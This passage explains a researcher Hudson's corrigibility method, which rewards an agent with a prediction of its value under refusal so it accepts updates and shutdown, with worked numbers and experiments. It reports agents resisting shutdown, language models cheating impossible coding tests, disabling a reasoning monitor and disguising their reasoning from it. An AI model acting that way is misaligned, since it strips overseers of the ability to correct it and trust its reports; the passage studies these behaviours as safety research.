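| Unplug, then do the task | refuse | 90 | 90 |
| Unplug, then do the task | accept | 90 | 91 |

Under G, the agent ignores the request, and if it couldn't do that, it would unplug the switch. Under the new goal, it leaves the switch alone and stops when asked. But if unplugging had no downside for the agent, it would be indifferent between unplugging and not, so Hudson says that interfering with the update channel must have a downside.

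Like utility indifference, this method compensates the agent for what it would have expected without the update. But the agent can't benefit from the earlier device that presses the button when a task fails, because the predicted value with refusal is 50 with or without the device. The agent gets the reward for that prediction whether or not anyone presses the button, so it can't arrange to be compensated only when it has been unlucky. Hudson adds that the agent can receive the reward after choosing an act but before performing it. Any change the act makes to the agent's beliefs or goals then comes too late to affect the reward.

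The prediction is about what would happen if the agent did a, refused the update and then went on pursuing G. But the agent doesn't pursue G and would accept the next update, so accurately predicting its own future behaviour would give the wrong reward.

### Predicting the results of a refusal

Hudson describes the prediction as conditional on preventing updates, which could mean either learning that the agent refuses or causing it to refuse. In the formal model, the two readings give the same answer if the agent knows the current state, because the state then includes everything relevant and the choice of act provides no further information. They also give the same answer about the request for more time. If the machine could refuse shutdown, asking would be worth 160 and staying silent 100, whatever was on the schedule.

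They can differ if a refusal is evidence of something the agent can't see. Suppose the operators test each machine for a tendency to refuse updates and restrict the resources of those that seem to have it. A large task is worth 100 to an unrestricted machine and 20 to a restricted one, and a small task is worth 50 to either. The machine's credence that it is restricted is 0.10, but its credence conditional on refusing an update is 0.80.

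- *Evidential prediction:* the large task is worth 0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 100 = 36, so the machine chooses the small one.
- *Causal prediction:* the large task is worth 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 100 = 92, so the machine chooses the large one.

The causal choice is better, because the machine will accept updates and so probably isn't restricted. The bonus makes accepting better than refusing with either prediction. Hudson notes that this holds even if the prediction is inaccurate, as long as the agent uses the same one for both versions of an act. The kind of supposition therefore affects how well the agent does its work, but not whether it lets people correct it. Hudson's proof that the agent performs as well as before assumes that an agent's goal affects the world only through its acts, and operators who test for a tendency to refuse could violate that assumption.

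Another difficulty is that once the agent has learned to accept every update, P(a<sub>0</sub>) may be 0. Conditional probability then gives no value for refusing, and the agent gets no new experience of refusals. Hudson points out that if no update arrives, refusing and accepting lead to the same results, so the agent can learn about a<sub>0</sub> from those occasions. But this is safe only if updates are unrelated to luck. With the device that presses the button after every failure, the occasions without a press are all successes. An agent that learned only from them would make the same mistake as before, valuing building the device at 100 instead of 50.

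Hudson also suggests making the agent refuse at random with a small probability. A random refusal is not evidence that the operators have restricted the machine, so records of such refusals would support the causal figure of 92. However, the agent would then sometimes refuse an update that people wanted it to accept. Another problem is that if a system predicts the results of several acts, only the prediction about the act the agent performs can be checked, so the system may gain by predicting the others dishonestly. Hudson proposes having two predictors compete, so that neither gains from influencing the choice.

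In one of Hudson's experiments, small neural networks had to cross a square that sent a shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time to reach a target in a grid. Networks with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of runs in the two versions of the test where that square was active. None of the alternatives reached 10 per cent. The networks had first practised for 512 episodes in which they always refused shutdown, so they had seen what refusing led to.

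A later version of the paper tests whether language models can follow the same idea when a prompt describes it. Three models had to cheat to pass impossible coding tests while a monitor read their reasoning. When they could disable the monitor, Kimi-K2.5 did so 87.5 per cent of the time, GLM-5-Turbo always and GPT-OSS-120B 32.8 per cent of the time. Hudson then told them to act as though they would disable it, but not to do so. The rates fell to 3.1 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 and zero for the others, which may show little more than that the models followed the instruction not to disable the monitor. The change in Kimi-K2.5's reasoning is more interesting. It had tried to disguise its reasoning in over 40 per cent of cases under the other prompts, but did so in only 0.2 per cent under this one. It reasoned as openly as if nobody would be watching, although the monitor was still on and caught almost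 every attempt to cheat.
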